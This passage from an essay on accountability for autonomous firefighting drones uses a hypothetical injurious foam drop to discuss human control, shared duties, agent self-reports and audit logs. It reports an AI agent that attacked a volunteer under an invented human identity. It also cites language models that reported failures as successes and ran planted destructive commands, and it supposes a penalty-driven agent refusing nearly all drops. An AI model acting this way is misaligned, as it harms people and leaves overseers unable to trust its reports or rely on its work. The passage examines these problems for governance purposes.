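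The report's idea of meaningful human control has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to relevant facts and to the reasons of the people responsible for it. The foam drone failed this condition because its software represented the woodpile as empty, and because the reason for the drop disappeared once a crew arrived to pull the pile apart. Tracing, much like traceability in the Delft study, requires that at least one responsible person or institution can understand what the system can do and the possible consequences. The manufacturer might have known about the vision model's weakness, and the county about its shift changes, without either connecting the two.

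For the town's fire, the duties could look like this:

- The vision model's developer tells the manufacturer in which conditions the model misses people.
- The manufacturer makes the software display "unknown" in those conditions.
- The county sets expiry times and rehearses handovers before fire season.
- The operations section chief tells the air operations branch before sending a crew into a drop area.
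- The branch director closes the area to drops until the crew leaves.
- The incident commander makes pending machine actions part of every handover.

Any one of the last four would probably have prevented the injury, and each is assigned to someone who can carry it out. This is the main advantage over making a single operator answer for the whole system.

Its weakness is that shared duties can let people avoid responsibility. If the county and the manufacturer both have to check the default settings, each may assume that the other has. Longo also warns that organisations tend to turn principles into checklists and audit trails, which can demonstrate control on paper without supporting anyone's judgment. The report reviews existing literature, and its design advice consists of working hypotheses. No fire service has yet shown that explicit duties change who gets blamed after an accident.

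Longo adds the easily forgotten duty of looking after the operators. Distance doesn't reliably protect them from distress. They may watch in close detail as someone gets hurt and be unable to help, and they can feel lasting remorse even when they broke no rule and nobody blames them. The outgoing operator may well feel such remorse about the woodpile, whatever the review concludes.

These first two approaches work well together. One named person can give the initial account of each decision, and reviewers can then trace the duties back to the county and the companies.

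### Agents that give accounts

Cranefield and Oren ask what it would take for a software agent to participate in accountability, whereas most research treats the agent as something people must be accountable for. Such an agent would need to work out what it has to account for and to whom, preserve the relevant information before anyone asks for it, answer questions, and change its behaviour afterwards. It could also demand that other agents account for their actions.

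At the woodpile, the foam drone's software might report at 6:16 that it had dropped its load and that a person had been in the area. The operator could ask which approval it had relied on and why it had treated the area as empty. The software would identify the 5:50 approval, and it might report that the camera had found nobody but that heat had obscured part of the picture. Before the next flight, the drone manager could send all five drones new rules that approvals expire after two minutes and that an obscured picture counts as "unknown". A fire service needs months to retrain its people, so this speed is an advantage, but a badly written rule would reach all the drones just as quickly.

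Cranefield and Oren also think accountability could motivate agents, because a program designed to avoid penalties should put more effort into the goals it is accountable for. They expect a program that can reason about accountability to avoid the excessive caution that people show. That seems optimistic, because an agent that loses more points for a harmful drop than for letting a shed burn may refuse nearly every drop near a house. The designers would have to set those penalties well, so the question of accountability would still involve people.

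The main objection is that nobody can punish an agent. Nguyen and colleagues point out that AI systems can't be sued as legal persons, punished as living beings or made to feel remorse. Bovens's definition of accountability requires that an actor be able to face consequences, which seems to exclude an agent that can't.

One reply is that punishment is only one of the four remedies. An agent can help correct an error, and engineers can change the agent to make the error less likely to recur. A forum can also withdraw the power it delegated. For example, the county could bar the drone from dropping foam near buildings until it passes new tests. This would protect people whether or not the drone minded. An agent's account can also be useful in itself, because it may reveal something nobody else recorded.

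The reply works for learning and control but not for justice. The injured firefighter needs money and perhaps an apology, which a program can't provide, so somebody with assets and a reputation must be accountable for every agent. Nguyen and colleagues examined a case without such a person. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system, published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator. The researchers checked the case and the system against 20 conditions that make accountability unachievable, and found 17 of them. In their view, better standards can't fix such an arrangement while it lasts, because nobody in it can be held accountable. A fire service can avoid this by requiring every agent to have a named owner before it checks in.

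Reviewers should also treat an agent's account as a lead, to be checked against the flight data, the radio recording and what people saw. The language models that Ramos Silva and Burke tested often reported failures as successes, and in 13 of the failed trials the model had carried out a destructive command that the researchers had planted. In those trials, "I followed my instructions" could be true but leave out that the instructions came from somebody with no authority.

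### What the record must hold

Wildland firefighters commonly hold an after-action review soon after the work ends. They discuss what they planned, what happened, why it happened, and what to do next time. A drone can record exactly where it was and when its tank opened. To explain why it opened, the firefighters need a record that connects the drone's action to the people and rules behind it.

| Item | Entry for the 6:15 drop | What it reveals |
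|---|---|---|
| Order | Put foam on the woodpile | The purpose ended when the crew arrived to pull the pile apart |
| Issuer | Outgoing operator, from the county's control station | The person who gave the order had left |
| Rule version | The four checks and the vision model, as installed that day | The rules set no expiry time |
| Information shown | A clear thermal picture at 5:50, and no list of approved drops at 6:00 | The incoming operator had no warning |
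| Approval | Outgoing operator, 5:50, no expiry | The approval was 25 minutes old |
| Action | Tank opened at 6:15, with position, height and amount | The drone did what the order specified |
| Outcome | Fire out, one firefighter injured | The checks passed but the drop was unsafe |

Agencies probably neglect the information shown to the operator more than any other item. The record needs to include what was on the operator's screen, including alerts hidden behind other windows. The drone's camera feed isn't enough, because the operator may have been looking at another drone. The rule version is also easy to lose, since an overnight update may replace the software that made the decision.

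Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes evidence that an organisation followed a process from evidence that lets others judge whether the process was adequate. The system should record enough evidence at the time of a decision for reviewers to reconstruct and evaluate it. In Solozobov's fraud detection example, a model gives a payment a risk score of 0.72, just under the 0.75 that would trigger a human review, and the payment turns out to be fraudulent. Reviewers can't evaluate that decision from a log containing only "approved". They need the score, the threshold and the reason for setting it there. The same applies when a drone's vision model detects a person with 72% confidence but the drone stops only at 75%.

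The task is harder for groups of agents. Solozobov compared how well four kinds of system could fill in a six-part record, which included the context, the logic and any human override. Systems with fixed rules could complete five parts by design, while systems of autonomous agents could fully complete none. Those agent systems split decisions among programs that may belong to different companies, and each company may keep only its own fragment. Solozobov also devised the record format, and analyzed designs rather than testing working systems. Still, the comparison supports having ordinary software make the final check before a drop, because that step at least would leave a complete record.

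The agency also has to keep the record long enough for claims and lawsuits. In California, an injured person generally has six months to file a claim against a public agency, and a lawsuit against a manufacturer can come later. A drone that overwrites its logs after 30 days could destroy the evidence before anyone asks for it. After a serious injury, someone other than the drone crew should copy the logs at once, including those the manufacturer holds.

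Reviewers then have to decide what kind of failure occurred. Longo suggests separating culpable violations, breakdowns of competence or overload, and reasonable disagreements about the rules. The log may look identical in all three cases. If the incoming operator had switched off the alerts to watch a film, discipline would be appropriate. If they had been answering three other drones, the county should reduce the number of drones or requests. If they had seen the approval and believed that an operator should honour a predecessor's decisions, the rule itself needs discussion.

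### Complete logs without control

Every entry in the woodpile record could be accurate, and the record would contain a valid order, a valid approval and four passed checks. But nobody decided at 6:15 whether foam should fall on that spot, because the software only confirmed that its conditions were met. An auditor who checked that each required field was filled in would find nothing wrong.

An approval in a log proves that someone pressed a button, and perhaps who it was, but not that they understood the request or had time to refuse it. Solozobov acknowledges that a record of a human override doesn't show whether the person exercised judgment or went through the motions. Longo describes how an organisation can turn a legal demand for oversight into a confirmation prompt on a screen. The prompt produces a record each time, so the organisation can demonstrate compliance even if operators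 have learned to click through.

Approval times and camera use can help show whether an operator was checking each drop. If an operator approved 200 drops in a row, each within two seconds and without opening the camera picture, a reviewer should doubt that they were checking. But the operator may have been watching the drones directly or listening to the crew on the radio. Slow approvals don't prove that the operator was checking, since the operator may have been busy with something else. The reviewer still has to ask what the operator knew and expected.

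Accident investigators sometimes use a substitution test to judge whether another qualified person would have done the same in that position. The county could replay the incoming operator's screen and radio traffic from 6:00 to 6:15 for several other operators, without telling them how it ended, and let them intervene. If most of them stop the drop, the incoming operator should have to explain why they didn't. If most let it happen, the county should change the display and the handover before it disciplines anyone.
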